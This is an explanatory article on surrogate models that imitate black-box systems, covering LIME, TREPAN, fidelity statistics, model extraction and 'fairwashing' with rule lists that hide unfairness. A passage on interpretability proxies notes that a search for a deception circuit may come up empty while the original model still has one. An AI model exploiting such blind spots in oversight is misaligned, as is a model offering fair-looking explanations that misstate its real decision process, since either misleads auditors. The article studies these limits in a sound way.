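# Editable surrogate models that reproduce a black-box system's behaviour

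## What a surrogate model is and what it is built for

A surrogate model is a simple procedure built to give the same outputs as a more complicated system. It may be a decision tree, a short program or an automaton (a machine that moves between a fixed set of states by fixed rules). The original system is usually a black box, which means the surrogate's builder knows it only by the outputs it gives for different inputs. The term "black box" comes from electrical engineering, where engineers had to work out what they could about the contents of a sealed box using only its input and output terminals. Today a black box is more often a machine-learning model whose workings are hidden, either because its owner keeps them secret or because it contains too many numbers for anyone to follow.

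A hypothetical black box decides on loans using each applicant's income, which ranges from 0 to 100, and debt ratio, which ranges from 0 to 1. Both are spread evenly over their ranges, and neither depends on the other. The hidden rule approves applicants with an income above 40 and a debt ratio below 0.5. It also approves anyone with an income above 98, whatever their debt ratio. An outsider who has seen a fair number of decisions might well write down only the rule about incomes above 40 and debt ratios below 0.5. That rule is a surrogate, and a rather good one. It differs from the original only for applicants with an income above 98 and a debt ratio of 0.5 or more, who make up 1 percent of all applicants (half of 2 percent). The original approves 31 percent of applicants and the surrogate approves 30 percent.

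### What an outsider can see

Whether the outsider finds the second half of the rule depends on what access he has. Someone who can only watch the lender's decisions has to wait for a rich applicant with heavy debts. If 1 percent of applicants fit that description, the chance that none appears in 100 decisions is 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37 percent. If such people never apply to this lender, watching will never reveal the exception.

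Auditors of commercial software often have limited access to the system they are examining. *Distill-and-Compare* (2017), which studies commercial risk scores, notes that the sellers seldom allow unrestricted queries, let alone release the model or its training data. Its method therefore uses a fixed set of records that already contain both the score and what later happened.

An outsider who can choose the inputs is much better off than one who can only watch. A single query, meaning one input and the output it returns, is enough to expose the exception if the input is an income of 99 with a debt ratio of 0.9, but the outsider still needs some reason to try that input. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) defines black-box access as being able to design inputs, give them to the system and analyse the results, so an outsider who can only watch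 has less than black-box access.

The amount of information the system returns also matters. If the lender returns only a label, approved or refused, the outsider has to find the income threshold by trial and error, with a yes at 50, a no at 30, a yes at 45 and so on. If the lender also disclosed by how many points an applicant clears the threshold, a single approval would be enough to place it at 40. Writers on auditing distinguish between these kinds of access. Casper and colleagues count a model's sampling probabilities (the odds it assigns to each possible next word, for instance) as "grey-box" access, which gives a limited view of the inside. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), a discussion of access in AI auditing, also lists log-probabilities as a separate type of access. Writers on surrogates tend to say "black box" in both cases.

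*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit, and credits it with working the same way on every kind of model and giving results that are faithful to how the system would behave in practice. Casper and colleagues are more critical. They point out that a modern AI system has far too many possible inputs to test them all, so auditors rely on rules of thumb about which ones matter, and failures that ordinary test sets do not touch stay hidden. Auditors also cannot separate the system's components from outside, such as a filter that screens the inputs and the model behind it.

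These views are compatible, since an observed output is good evidence of how the system handles the input that produced it and much weaker evidence of how it handles untried inputs. A surrogate can therefore only extrapolate to inputs its builder never tested. If the system combines a filter and a model, the surrogate reproduces them as a single procedure. For example, the lender's rule about incomes above 98 may be a separate module added years later, but no surrogate could reveal that.

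### Explaining the original and replacing it

People can read a surrogate model to understand the original system, which keeps making the decisions, or they can run the surrogate in place of the original.

*Distill-and-Compare* belongs to the first kind, and the seller's model stays in service throughout the audit. The auditor trains a transparent model to reproduce the seller's risk scores, trains a second transparent model of the same class on the real outcomes, and compares the two. A difference between them suggests where the scores depart from what the outcomes support. The auditor then uses a statistical test to check whether the seller's model used information missing from the auditor's records.

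The same mistake has different consequences in the two uses. Consider an applicant with an income of 99 and a debt ratio of 0.7. If the surrogate serves as an explanation, someone who consults it will wrongly expect a refusal, but the applicant will still get the loan. If the surrogate has replaced the original, the applicant will be refused. When the lender changes its rule, an explanation goes out of date, while a replacement continues to work as before.

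A surrogate that replaces the original system must also return an output for every input it receives, including kinds of input its builder never thought to query, whereas an explanation can be useful even if it holds for only one case. But the person replacing the system may not want a perfect copy. They may consider the exception for high incomes a fault and want to edit it out.

### Global and local surrogates

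A global surrogate, such as the simple loan rule, reproduces the original over the whole range of inputs. Herbinger, Dandl and colleagues (2023) explain in *Leveraging Model-based Trees as Interpretable Surrogate Models for Model Distillation* that a model simple enough to read may be too simple to match a complicated original across all inputs, especially when the effect of one input depends on the value of another. A local surrogate describes the original only near one input.

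The best-known local method is LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, designed to explain single predictions of any classifier. Suppose a classifier has sorted a document into one of two classes and someone wants to know why. LIME makes many altered copies of the document by dropping words at random, runs the classifier on each copy, and gives each copy a weight that shrinks with its distance from the document. It then fits a linear model to the weighted results, and the words with the largest coefficients are the explanation. Formally, the explanation of an input x is

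ξ(x) = argmin over g in G of [ L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g) ]

Here f is the original, G is a class of simple models, L measures how badly the simple model g matches f near x, and Ω measures how complex g is. In the linear version

L = Σ πₓ(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))², with πₓ(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

where z is an altered copy, z′ records which words it still contains, D is a distance and σ sets the width of the neighbourhood. Ω is simply a cap: no more than K words. Finding the best K words exactly is intractable, so LIME first picks them with Lasso, a regression technique that pushes most coefficients to zero, and then fits their weights by least squares. The output f(z) is normally a probability, although a yes or no will do.

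Ribeiro and colleagues show that such an explanation can expose a flaw that test accuracy misses. They trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it classified 94 percent of the held-out posts correctly. LIME's explanation of one prediction relied on words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re". "Posting" appeared in 22 percent of the training examples, and 99 percent of those were in the atheism class. The classifier had learned an accidental pattern in the message headers.

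But Ribeiro and colleagues themselves point out that features that matter near one input may not matter overall, and the reverse. They add that if the original is highly nonlinear even close to the input, no linear explanation may be faithful. The explanation can also change with the width of the neighbourhood. For example, the original approves the applicant with an income of 99 and a debt ratio of 0.6. We can fit a linear surrogate by LIME's general recipe, with equal weights inside a box. If the box runs from 97 to 100 in income and from 0.55 to 0.65 in debt ratio, approval inside it depends on income alone, and the debt ratio gets no weight. If we widen the box to incomes from 60 to 100 and debt ratios from 0.2 to 1, least squares gives the debt ratio seven and a half times the weight of income, when each is measured across its own range. It also puts this applicant's approval at 0.49,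 just under even odds, although the applicant and the black box are unchanged. Herbinger and colleagues call this instability a major drawback of LIME, and several later variants try to reduce it.

Reading many local explanations side by side can give a general picture, but it is laborious. Herbinger and colleagues examine a compromise, the regional surrogate. An algorithm fits a simple linear model to all the data, searches for the split that best divides the data into two groups with a better-fitting model in each, and repeats this within each group until further splits improve the fit too little. The result is a tree with a small linear model at the end of each branch, and together the branches form a global surrogate. On the loan data, a split at an income of 98 would isolate the exception. But the exception lies in a strip that holds 2 percent of the applicants, so an algorithm that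 stops splitting when the gain is small may well stop before finding it.

### Emulators and internal parts

Engineers use the term "surrogate model" slightly differently. A designer looking for the best wing shape may have to simulate the airflow around thousands of candidates, and one simulation can take hours or days. So the designer runs a limited number of simulations, fits a fast approximation to the results and searches that instead. This approximation is also called an emulator or metamodel. The statistical methods overlap a good deal with those above, and in both cases the builder works from inputs and outputs, but the engineer's purpose is speed. The engineer can generally read the simulation's code, and it does not matter if the emulator is a neural network that nobody can follow. Such an emulator would not help someone who wants to inspect or edit the rule.

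A surrogate also differs from an account of a network's internal workings. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to identify the internal components that produce a given behaviour, which, as Casper and colleagues explain, requires access to the network's weights (its learned parameters) or activations (the values it computes along the way). A surrogate needs neither, but it supports claims only about outputs. The lender's computer might test for incomes above 98 first or last, or look up every applicant in an enormous table, and make the same decisions. Even a surrogate that agreed with it on every applicant would not show which method it used.

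### From system identification to rule extraction

Control engineers were the first to turn the problem into a discipline, which they call system identification. The survey *Four Encounters with System Identification* dates the field's roots in automatic control to at least 1956, and Gaines, in *General System Identification*, credits Lotfi Zadeh with introducing the term that year. In Zadeh's formulation, the investigator has a black box, the set of inputs it accepts and a class of models known in advance to contain a match. The investigator must observe the box's responses and find a model in the class that responds identically to every input.

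Gaines, writing some two decades later, thought this requirement was both too strict and too weak. Real systems are noisy, so identical responses may be impossible. Several models may also match equally well, so something else, usually simplicity, has to decide between them. A rich enough class of models will fit any data. When Gaines modelled random sequences with deterministic automata, the number of states came close to the length of the sequence, so the model was little more than a copy of the record. He proposed accepting a set of models instead of a single one, provided that each more complex model fits better than the simpler ones.

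The loan example gives such a set if we compare decision trees by their number of leaves, the end points that each hold a decision. A tree with one leaf, which refuses everybody, matches the original on 69% of applicants. The best tree with two leaves uses only the debt ratio and matches on 79%. The simple surrogate has three leaves and matches on 99%, and adding a fourth leaf, for incomes above 98, brings full agreement. Which of the four to use depends on the purpose, and Gaines insisted that the problem statement should include the purpose, since people often control complex systems quite well with crude knowledge.

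The question returned in another form in the 1990s, because neural networks performed well but their users could not say why. Baron's *Knowledge Extraction From Neural Networks* describes them as black boxes whose decisions nobody can explain, and surveys attempts to extract rules or automata from them. For the same reason, Thrun aimed to compile a network into compact if-then rules in *Extracting Rules from Artificial Neural Networks with Distributed Representations*. Andrews, Diederich and Tickle (1995) warned in *Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules* that trained networks might never realise their full potential without some capacity for explanation.

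Many of these rule-extraction techniques worked through the network node by node, so they were not black-box methods. *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (Craven and Shavlik, 1995) instead presents TREPAN, an algorithm that grows a decision tree by querying the network. *Understanding the data*, a set of notes on the field, lists this choice as one of the main differences between extraction methods. Another is the quality of the extracted rules, for which the notes list accuracy and fidelity to the network separately. The distinction matters because rules that copy a network perfectly also copy its errors.

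## Fidelity and what it does not show

Fidelity measures how well a surrogate matches the original, and the figure always refers to a particular range of inputs. Write f for the original, g for the surrogate and D for the input distribution, meaning how often each kind of input occurs. If the system returns labels such as "approved" and "refused", then

fidelity = P( g(x) = f(x) ), with x drawn at random from D

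In practice the builder runs both procedures on n inputs from D and divides the number of matches by n. Numerical outputs seldom match to the last decimal place, so there the builder measures the distance between them. Bonasera and Carrizosa (2024), in *A Unified Approach to Extract Interpretable Rules from Tree Ensembles*, name two common measures, the mean squared error and the fraction of unexplained variance:

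mean squared error = E[ (g(x) − f(x))² ]

unexplained variance = E[ (g(x) − f(x))² ] / Var( f(x) )

Dividing by the variance puts the error on a scale where 0 is a perfect match. A surrogate that always returned the original's average output would score 1.

The simple loan surrogate, which leaves out the exception for incomes above 98, has a fidelity of 99% on ordinary applicants, while refusing everyone scores 69%. If the original approved only one applicant in a hundred, refusing everyone would also score 99%. A fidelity figure therefore means little until we know what a constant answer would score. The unexplained variance already includes a comparison with a constant answer, the average. If approval counts as 1 and refusal as 0, the simple surrogate scores 0.047 and refusing everyone scores 1.45, which is worse than guessing the average. We can also report agreement on approvals and refusals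 separately, as Poyiadzi, Renard and colleagues (2021) do in *Understanding surrogate explanations*. Both the simple surrogate and refusing everyone match every refusal, but the surrogate also matches 30 of every 31 approvals, and refusing everyone matches none.

The share of matching labels also weights every disagreement equally, but for a controller, such as one that steers a robot, a single wrong action may matter more than a hundred harmless disagreements.

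### Accuracy, functional equivalence and mechanism

Accuracy measures how often a model's outputs match the truth, while fidelity measures how often they match the original's outputs, right or wrong. Suppose the lender's system correctly predicts whether an applicant will repay in 70% of cases. A perfect copy of it has a fidelity of 100% and an accuracy of 70%. A model that is right in 95% of cases can have a fidelity of at most 75%. When two models agree, they are both right or both wrong, so their accuracies can differ by 25 percentage points only if they disagree on at least 25% of applicants.

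*High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (2019) sorts attempts at model extraction (building a copy from the answers to queries) by whether they aim for accuracy or fidelity. A copy made for accuracy should do the job as well as the original but need not repeat its mistakes, whereas a copy made for fidelity should repeat them, as an auditor would want. High fidelity can be hard to reach even with generous access. *Beyond Slow Signs in High-fidelity Model Extraction* (2024) cites a study in which the copier had the original's training data and settings, and the best copy still matched the original only 93.4% of the time.

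Functional equivalence is stricter than fidelity because it requires agreement on every possible input. It guarantees 100% fidelity on any input distribution, but a surrogate can reach 100% fidelity on one distribution without it. For example, if nobody with an income above 98 ever applies to this lender, the simple surrogate has 100% fidelity on the lender's applicants but is not functionally equivalent to the original. *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* notes that realistic inputs tend to fill only a small part of the input space, which makes high fidelity much easier to reach than functional equivalence.

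Even functionally equivalent models can reach their outputs in different ways, so Bonasera and Carrizosa distinguish external fidelity (agreement between outputs) from internal fidelity (agreement between decision processes). They call internal fidelity hard to assess. The usual test that works on any type of model ranks the inputs by their importance to each model and compares the two rankings using a rank correlation such as Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones.

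Comparing importance rankings is a coarse test. One way to measure the importance of income is to replace each applicant's income with a randomly drawn one and count how often the decision changes. In the original loan system, the decision changes 26% of the time for income and 29% for the debt ratio. In the simple surrogate, the figures are 24% and 30%, so the rankings agree and τ is 1. But for an applicant with an income above 98, the debt ratio has no effect on the original's decision and completely determines the surrogate's. Importance scores of this kind also depend only on inputs and outputs, so two functionally equivalent systems will receive the same scores even if they work differently inside.

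### What a clean test proves

The simple surrogate disagrees with the black-box system on about 1% of random queries, yet it has a 37% chance of passing a test of a hundred such queries without a mismatch.

Let ε be the true disagreement rate, which is 1 minus the fidelity on D. If the queries are independent draws from D, the probability that all n of them agree is

(1 − ε)ⁿ ≤ e^(−εn)

Setting the right-hand side equal to 0.05 and solving for ε gives

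ε = ln(20) / n ≈ 3 / n

If the disagreement rate were above 3/n, a test of n queries would have less than a 5% chance of finding no mismatches. A builder who finds none can therefore state with 95% confidence that the disagreement rate is at most 3/n. After 100 queries without a mismatch, that bound is 3%, which does not rule out the lender's exception at 1%. Lowering the bound to 1% takes 300 queries without a mismatch, and lowering it to one in a million takes three million. A single mismatch during the test raises the bound to about 4.7/n.

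The 95% describes the test, not any one surrogate. Among surrogates that disagree with their originals at a rate above 3/n, fewer than one in twenty would pass.

The calculation also assumes that the builder fixed the surrogate before drawing the test queries. A table that stores the original's answers to a hundred queries will match all hundred, and may be wrong everywhere else. Testing many candidates causes a milder form of the same problem. If 20 surrogates each disagree with the original on 3% of inputs, and each is tested on its own hundred queries, the chance that at least one matches the original on all hundred is about 62%. A builder who tests k candidates can allow for this by replacing ln(20) with ln(20k), which for 20 candidates doubles the bound to about 6/n.

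### When the inputs change

The bound holds only for the distribution that supplied the test queries. If later inputs come from a different distribution, in which no kind of input is more than c times as common as before, the disagreement rate can grow by at most a factor of c, so the bound becomes 3c/n. But if the new distribution includes inputs that never occurred in the old one, no value of c is large enough, and the test provides no bound.

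The simple loan surrogate disagrees with the original only at incomes above 98, where its fidelity is 50%. Ordinarily 2% of applicants earn that much, so its overall fidelity is 99%. With both procedures unchanged, fidelity would drop to 90% at a new branch in a rich district where 20% of applicants earn that much. It would drop to 50% if the branch took applications only from people with incomes above 98, and to zero if those applicants all had debt ratios of 0.5 or more as well. The exception could also be so narrow that no practical number of random queries would have found it beforehand.

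Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, looked for this effect in neural networks. They trained small transformers (the type of network behind most language models), simplified one part of each, and checked whether the simplified version still behaved like the original on unfamiliar inputs. The simplified versions were not black-box surrogates, because the researchers had full access to the networks, but the researchers judged them partly by the same measure, how often their predictions matched the original's.

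In the main experiment, a two-layer network had to predict closing brackets in sequences of nested brackets. The 200,000 training sequences used 20 types of bracket, nested up to 10 deep. After training, the network closed brackets perfectly in familiar patterns, almost perfectly in new ones, and with about 75% accuracy in sequences nested more deeply than any it had seen. Its second attention layer found the most recent bracket still open. Attention works by comparing vectors, and Friedman and colleagues simplified this layer by keeping only the few directions in which those vectors varied most.

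With four directions left, the simplified network made the same prediction as the original in nearly 100% of cases with familiar patterns. On new patterns, the original still did almost perfectly, but the two networks' predictions differed considerably. Sorting the vectors into clusters and replacing each vector with the centre of its cluster had a similar effect. In both cases, anyone who relied on the simplified network would have expected the original to fail where it succeeded.

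A third simplification put all the attention on the single highest-scoring bracket, which required no data to fit. It matched the original in every test except the one with deeper nesting, where it did slightly better. This error is in the opposite direction from the earlier one, and a safety tester would probably find it more worrying because it makes the original look more reliable than it is.

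The researchers repeated the experiment with four-layer networks that predicted the next character in Java functions. Agreement was lower on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java, but it was no lower on Java functions with deeper nesting. They suggest this is because the surrounding text in code written by people gives other clues to the right bracket. The gap between Java and the other languages was largest where the network had to do something exact, such as closing a bracket or repeating a name used earlier in the function. For repeated names, simplifying a single attention component cut agreement to 75% on Java and to as low as 61% on the other languages.

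Friedman and colleagues offer two explanations. They had fitted the data-based simplifications to 1,000 training sequences, so the sample may have lacked features that matter only for unfamiliar inputs. The simplification may also have discarded features that were present but accounted for little of the variation. The lender's exception, which affects only 1% of decisions, is such a feature. The networks were tiny even by the standards of the time, and the researchers simplified only one component at a time, so their percentages can't be used to estimate the gap in a large model.

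### The proxy fidelity problem

The same question now arises for much larger models. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability often study a proxy, a more readable network trained to reproduce the values a model computes internally. A sparse autoencoder, for example, rewrites those values as a combination of a few learned features. A cross-layer transcoder replaces some of the model's processing blocks, and researchers then trace how its features influence one another. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe the "proxy fidelity problem", the difficulty of telling whether the proxy has learned the model's mechanism or merely reproduces its behaviour. Two networks can compute the same output by different algorithms, so a proxy may contain features and circuits (groups of components that together perform some function) that do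 not exist in the original.

The problem matters most when researchers look for something dangerous and do not find it. Barez and colleagues point out that if researchers search a proxy for a circuit that produces deception and find none, the original may still have one. They also note that a circuit typically accounts for only 60 to 80% of the variation in the behaviour it is meant to explain, and that the rest may include rare cases and backup pathways. They want researchers to state how much they examined, for example by reporting that they found no deception circuit among the components with the top 10% of scores, rather than that none exists.

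Studying a small network closely may not settle how it works either. Barez and colleagues describe three explanations of the algorithm that networks learn for certain operations in group theory, each of which fitted a good deal of evidence. A second team argued that the first team's explanation was incomplete and proposed another, and a third team found both incomplete and proposed a broader account that included them.

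One remedy they propose is the interchange intervention. The researcher runs the original on one input, saves an internal value, and inserts that value while the original processes a different input. If the proxy describes the mechanism correctly, it should predict how the output changes. Suppose the lender's program first records whether the applicant earns more than 98 and uses this record later. Copying a "yes" from a high earner's run into the run for someone with an income of 60 and a debt ratio of 0.8 should turn a refusal into an approval. A four-leaf tree that matches every decision would fail this test if it had no counterpart to the record.

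The test requires access to the original's internals, which the builder of a black-box surrogate does not have. Barez and colleagues also suggest looking for a theoretical limit on how much the internal computations of a proxy and its original can differ when their outputs match to a given degree. Nobody has a general result of this kind yet.

### Complexity, fidelity and coverage

Poyiadzi and colleagues add coverage to the trade-off between simplicity and fidelity. Coverage is the size of the input region the surrogate is meant to describe. In one of their toy examples, a decision tree with seven leaves matched a black box on 92% of a grid of points spanning the data. If the same tree had to cover only part of that grid, it could do at least as well, or a smaller tree could reach the same 92%.

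In the loan example, a tree needs four leaves to match the original on all applicants. Three leaves are enough for incomes up to 98, which cover 98% of applicants, and two are enough for incomes between 40 and 98, which cover 58%. A single leaf that approves everyone has perfect fidelity for incomes above 98, but only 2% of applicants are in that range. Readers therefore need to know which applicants a surrogate covers to interpret a claim that it has one rule and 100% fidelity.

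Poyiadzi and colleagues varied the coverage. They trained a neural network on a standard dataset of two interlocking crescents, chose one point to explain, and drew 2,000 points from a circle around it. Then they fitted a linear classifier to the network's answers and repeated the process with circles of different sizes. Fidelity rose as the circle shrank and then levelled off. The explanation also changed. The first input counted in favour of one class in the largest circle but against that class in smaller ones. The researchers recommend that users look at a range of circle sizes instead of trusting one. When surrogates have equal fidelity and complexity, they prefer the one with wider coverage because it applies to more cases.

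A loan officer explaining one refusal might accept a one-line rule that covers only a narrow range of cases, but a surrogate that replaces the original system has to cover every case, which makes it more complex or lowers its fidelity.

### Hiding the factor that drives decisions

Suppose the lender's records also include the value of each applicant's house, and that so far every applicant with an income above 40, and no one else, has owned a house worth more than a certain amount. A surrogate that tests house value instead of income has the same 99% fidelity as before. Someone would have to query the original about an applicant with a low income and an expensive house, or the reverse, to uncover the substitution.

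A company might make such a substitution on purpose. Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019), in *Fairwashing*, use that word for giving people the false impression that a machine-learning model respects ethical values. In their scenario, a group of people complain that a company's system has treated them unfairly, and the company responds with a readable surrogate. The surrogate reproduces most of the decisions that affected the group, but it is fairer than the system the company actually uses. The researchers define unfairness as the gap between two groups in how often they receive a favourable decision:

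unfairness = | P(favourable | group 1) − P(favourable | group 2) |

To produce these surrogates they wrote an algorithm called LaundryML. It searches through rule lists, which are sequences of if-then rules applied in order until one of them fits, for those with a low value of

(1 − β) · disagreement + β · unfairness + λ · K

Disagreement is the share of cases in which the rule list and the original differ, and K is the number of rules. A larger β gives more weight to looking fair, and a larger λ favours shorter lists. Because LaundryML returns many rule lists, the company can pick the most convenient one.

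Aïvodji and colleagues tried this on two public datasets. In Adult Income, drawn from the 1994 US census, the task is to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. In ProPublica Recidivism, which holds records of offenders in Florida, the task is to predict who will reoffend within two years. The original model in each case was a random forest, which combines many decision trees. The researchers generated 50 rule lists at each of 12 settings, discarded those more than half as unfair as the original, and chose the one with the highest fidelity from the rest. They then used a separate auditing tool to rank each model's inputs by importance.

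| | Adult Income | ProPublica Recidivism |
|---|---|---|
| Fidelity of the chosen rule list | 90.8% | 74.8% |
| Unfairness of the original | 0.13 | 0.17 |
| Unfairness of the rule list | 0.058 | 0.080 |
| Importance rank of the sensitive input | gender, from 2nd to last | race, from 5th to 13th |

The Adult Income result is more troubling than the ProPublica one. The Adult Income surrogate matched the original's decisions nine times out of ten, yet gender was its least important input and the original's second most important. The ProPublica surrogate failed to match a quarter of the original's decisions, and a careful auditor might have rejected it for that reason alone.

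Changing the decisions for 13% of the people in one group is enough to close a gap of 0.13 between two groups. If that group makes up a third of the population, those changes affect 4.3% of all decisions, so a surrogate could in principle show no gap and still have a fidelity of almost 96%. Fidelity within each group is more informative than overall fidelity, because the surrogate's gap can differ from the real one by at most the sum of the two groups' disagreement rates.

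A company can answer individual complaints in the same way. Aïvodji and colleagues took 2,634 women whom the Adult Income model had rejected and whose nearest neighbours in the data showed a gap of more than 0.05 between the sexes. For each woman, LaundryML found a rule list that also rejected her but showed no unfairness among those neighbours. These results support critics such as Cynthia Rudin, who object to explaining black boxes after the fact when the stakes are high.

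Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2021), in *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing*, found that testing a company's surrogate on people it was not prepared for would catch only a fraction of cases of fairwashing. Using four datasets and several types of original, they fitted surrogates with less than half the original's unfairness. Fidelity stayed above 92% on Adult Income, 96% on a bank's marketing data, 81% on a version of the Florida data and 90% on credit-card defaults. The credit-card figure is weak evidence, because the originals there had gaps of only 0.01 to 0.04. But on Adult Income and the Florida data, where the researchers show the comparison in detail, the surrogates did about as well on people whose records were not used to build them.

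The surrogates also often matched models other than the one they were built to imitate. One that matched a neural network on 95% of cases matched three other types of model, trained for the same task, on 93 to 95%. A company could therefore update its system and continue to use the old surrogate as its explanation.

Aïvodji and colleagues conclude that fidelity alone cannot show whether an explanation is honest. They suggest computing the lowest and highest unfairness among all surrogates that reach a given fidelity. If the range is wide, a fair-looking surrogate is no evidence that the original is fair. The range was wider on Adult Income than on the Florida data, which fits their finding that fairwashing was easier on Adult Income. An auditor with access to the original's decisions can calculate this measure of unfairness, the gap between two groups' approval rates, directly from those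 decisions without a surrogate.

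## Extracting decision trees and rules with queries

The simple loan surrogate is a small decision tree. It first tests whether the applicant's debt ratio is below 0.5. If not, the applicant reaches a leaf marked "refuse". If so, the tree tests whether income is above 40, which leads to "approve" or "refuse". Every applicant follows exactly one path through the tree, and the tests on that path are the reasons for the decision.

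Most programs grow a tree greedily. They choose the single test that separates the decisions best, divide the examples by the result, and repeat the search within each group without revisiting earlier choices. A common yardstick is Gini impurity, which for a group with a share p of approvals is

impurity = 1 − p² − (1 − p)²

Impurity is 0 when everyone in the group gets the same decision and 0.5 when approvals and refusals are equally common. Loan applicants as a whole have an impurity of 0.43. A test at a debt ratio of 0.5 lowers the average impurity to 0.26, while a test at an income of 40 lowers it only to 0.30, so the tree tests the debt ratio first. Greedy growth is a compromise. *Surrogate Graph Partitioning for Spatial Prediction* (2025) notes that constructing the best possible tree is NP-complete, so no known method does it quickly in every case, although faster computers have encouraged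 researchers to develop exact algorithms.

If a builder grows a tree from 100 past decisions alone, each branch has about 50 of them after the first test. Of the 50 applicants with debt ratios of 0.5 or more, only one, on average, earns more than 98. Every further test divides the examples again, so the lowest tests are chosen using only a few cases. Craven and Shavlik saw that query access removes this shortage, because the builder can make up as many inputs as it needs for any branch. Among 1,000 invented applicants in the high-debt branch, about 20 would earn more than 98, and the chance that none would is about two in a billion.

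### TREPAN

Craven and Shavlik's algorithm, TREPAN, begins by replacing the labels of the network's training examples with the network's own answers. It then grows the tree in five steps:

1. It picks the leaf where another test could raise fidelity most, using the score reach × (1 − fidelity). Reach is the share of inputs that arrive at the leaf, and fidelity here covers only those inputs.
2. It makes new inputs for that leaf. It draws each feature at random from that feature's distribution in the training data, within the limits set by the tests along the path, and the network labels the results.
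3. It finds the best test on a single feature, then tries adding conditions to form a test such as "at least two of these three".
4. It queries more inputs on each new branch to decide whether the branch needs further tests.
5. It repeats all this until no branch needs dividing or the tree reaches a size limit.

In the loan example, after the tree tests the debt ratio, the low-debt leaf scores 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 and the high-debt leaf scores 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.01, so TREPAN works on the low-debt leaf next. The "at least m of n" tests keep the tree short, because an ordinary tree needs five separate tests to express "at least two of these three".

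Craven and Shavlik set TREPAN to consider at least 1,000 examples before choosing each test, and to stop splitting a branch once there was 95% confidence that at least 95% of the inputs reaching it got the same answer. With these settings, TREPAN would miss the lender's exception however many queries it made, because the lender refuses 98% of applicants with high debts and TREPAN would stop splitting that branch. To catch the exception, the builder would have to set the tolerance for differing answers below 2%. *ReasonX* (2026), which describes a tool for reasoning about trees, uses a separate fidelity figure for each leaf. That figure would be 98% on the high-debt leaf, so a reader could at least see where the mismatches are.

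The evaluation used four tasks and networks with at most one layer of 40 hidden units. TREPAN's trees could have up to 15 tests. For comparison, Craven and Shavlik ran two ordinary tree learners, C4.5 and ID2-of-3, on the same data.

| | Heart disease | DNA promoters | Protein-coding DNA | Congressional votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fidelity of TREPAN's tree | 94.1% | 85.7% | 92.4% | 95.9% |
| Accuracy of the network | 84.5% | 90.6% | 94.1% | 92.2% |
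| Accuracy of TREPAN's tree | 81.8% | 87.6% | 91.4% | 90.8% |
| Accuracy of C4.5's tree | 71.0% | 84.4% | 90.3% | 89.2% |
| Accuracy of ID2-of-3's tree | 74.6% | 83.5% | 90.9% | 87.8% |
| Average number of tests, TREPAN | 11.8 | 9.2 | 10.0 | 11.2 |
| Average number of tests, C4.5 | 17.5 | 11.2 | 155.0 | 20.1 |

TREPAN's trees were more accurate than those of C4.5 and ID2-of-3 on every task, and the difference was statistically significant on all but the promoters task. They also had fewer tests, but a single TREPAN test can contain several conditions, and C4.5's trees had fewer conditions on three of the four tasks. C4.5 and ID2-of-3 learned from the true labels, whereas TREPAN learned from the network's. Craven and Shavlik did not report how well C4.5 would have done with the network's labels and no new queries, so the experiment cannot separate the benefit of querying from the benefit of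 copying a good network.

The promoter result also shows that a useful predictor can be a poor copy. The network was wrong on 9.4% of cases, the tree on 12.4%, and they disagreed on 14.3%. With only two classes, one of them is right whenever they disagree, so the tree was right in about 60% of the cases the network got wrong. An auditor using the tree to look for the network's mistakes would have found fewer than half of them.

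### Sampling from a model of the inputs

Because TREPAN draws each feature separately, it can invent odd applicants, such as a low earner with a mansion. Querying the black box about such an applicant would reveal whether a surrogate wrongly tests house value instead of income, but many of these queries describe people who will never apply. *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction* (Bastani, Kim and Bastani, 2017) presents a method that invents more realistic inputs. It fits a mixture of Gaussians to the existing inputs, which describes them as several overlapping clusters, each with its own centre and spread on every feature. One cluster might hold people with high incomes and expensive houses, and another people with neither.

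To sample inputs for a branch, the algorithm first reduces the tests along the path to one interval per feature, from sᵢ to tᵢ. "Income above 40" followed by "income above 60" becomes simply "above 60". It then picks a cluster j with probability proportional to

φⱼ · Πᵢ [ Φ((tᵢ − μⱼᵢ)/σⱼᵢ) − Φ((sᵢ − μⱼᵢ)/σⱼᵢ) ]

Here φⱼ is the cluster's share of the data, μⱼᵢ and σⱼᵢ are its centre and spread on feature i, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Each bracket is the probability that a value drawn from the cluster falls inside the interval. Finally, the algorithm draws each feature's value from the part of the cluster's bell curve that lies within the interval, so every input it draws reaches the branch. An older method, born-again trees, draws inputs from the whole distribution and discards those that don't reach the branch. If one input in a thousand reaches the branch, this method would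 have to draw about a million inputs to keep a thousand.

The original labels the sampled inputs, and the algorithm looks for the test with the largest gain:

gain = H(branch) − H(left part) − H(right part), with H(C) = P(C) · (1 − Σ_y P(f(x) = y | C)²)

H is the Gini impurity of a group multiplied by the share of inputs in it, so gains on different branches are comparable. On the loan data, after the test on debt ratio, a test at an income of 40 gains 0.24 on the low-debt branch and a test at 98 gains 0.02 on the high-debt branch. The algorithm adds the test with the larger gain first, then the other, and with enough samples the resulting four-leaf tree includes the exception. It stops early only when no test produces a gain. But the samples come from a model of past applicants, so if none of them earned close to 98, the algorithm would rarely or never generate an applicant who did. The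 same is true of TREPAN.

Bastani and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, the extracted tree converges to the tree that greedy growth would produce with unlimited samples. The theorem does not cover how well that greedy tree matches the original model. Suppose a lender approves people who have either an income above 50 or a debt ratio above 0.5, but not both. No single test then improves the prediction, so greedy growth stops at one leaf that is right half the time.

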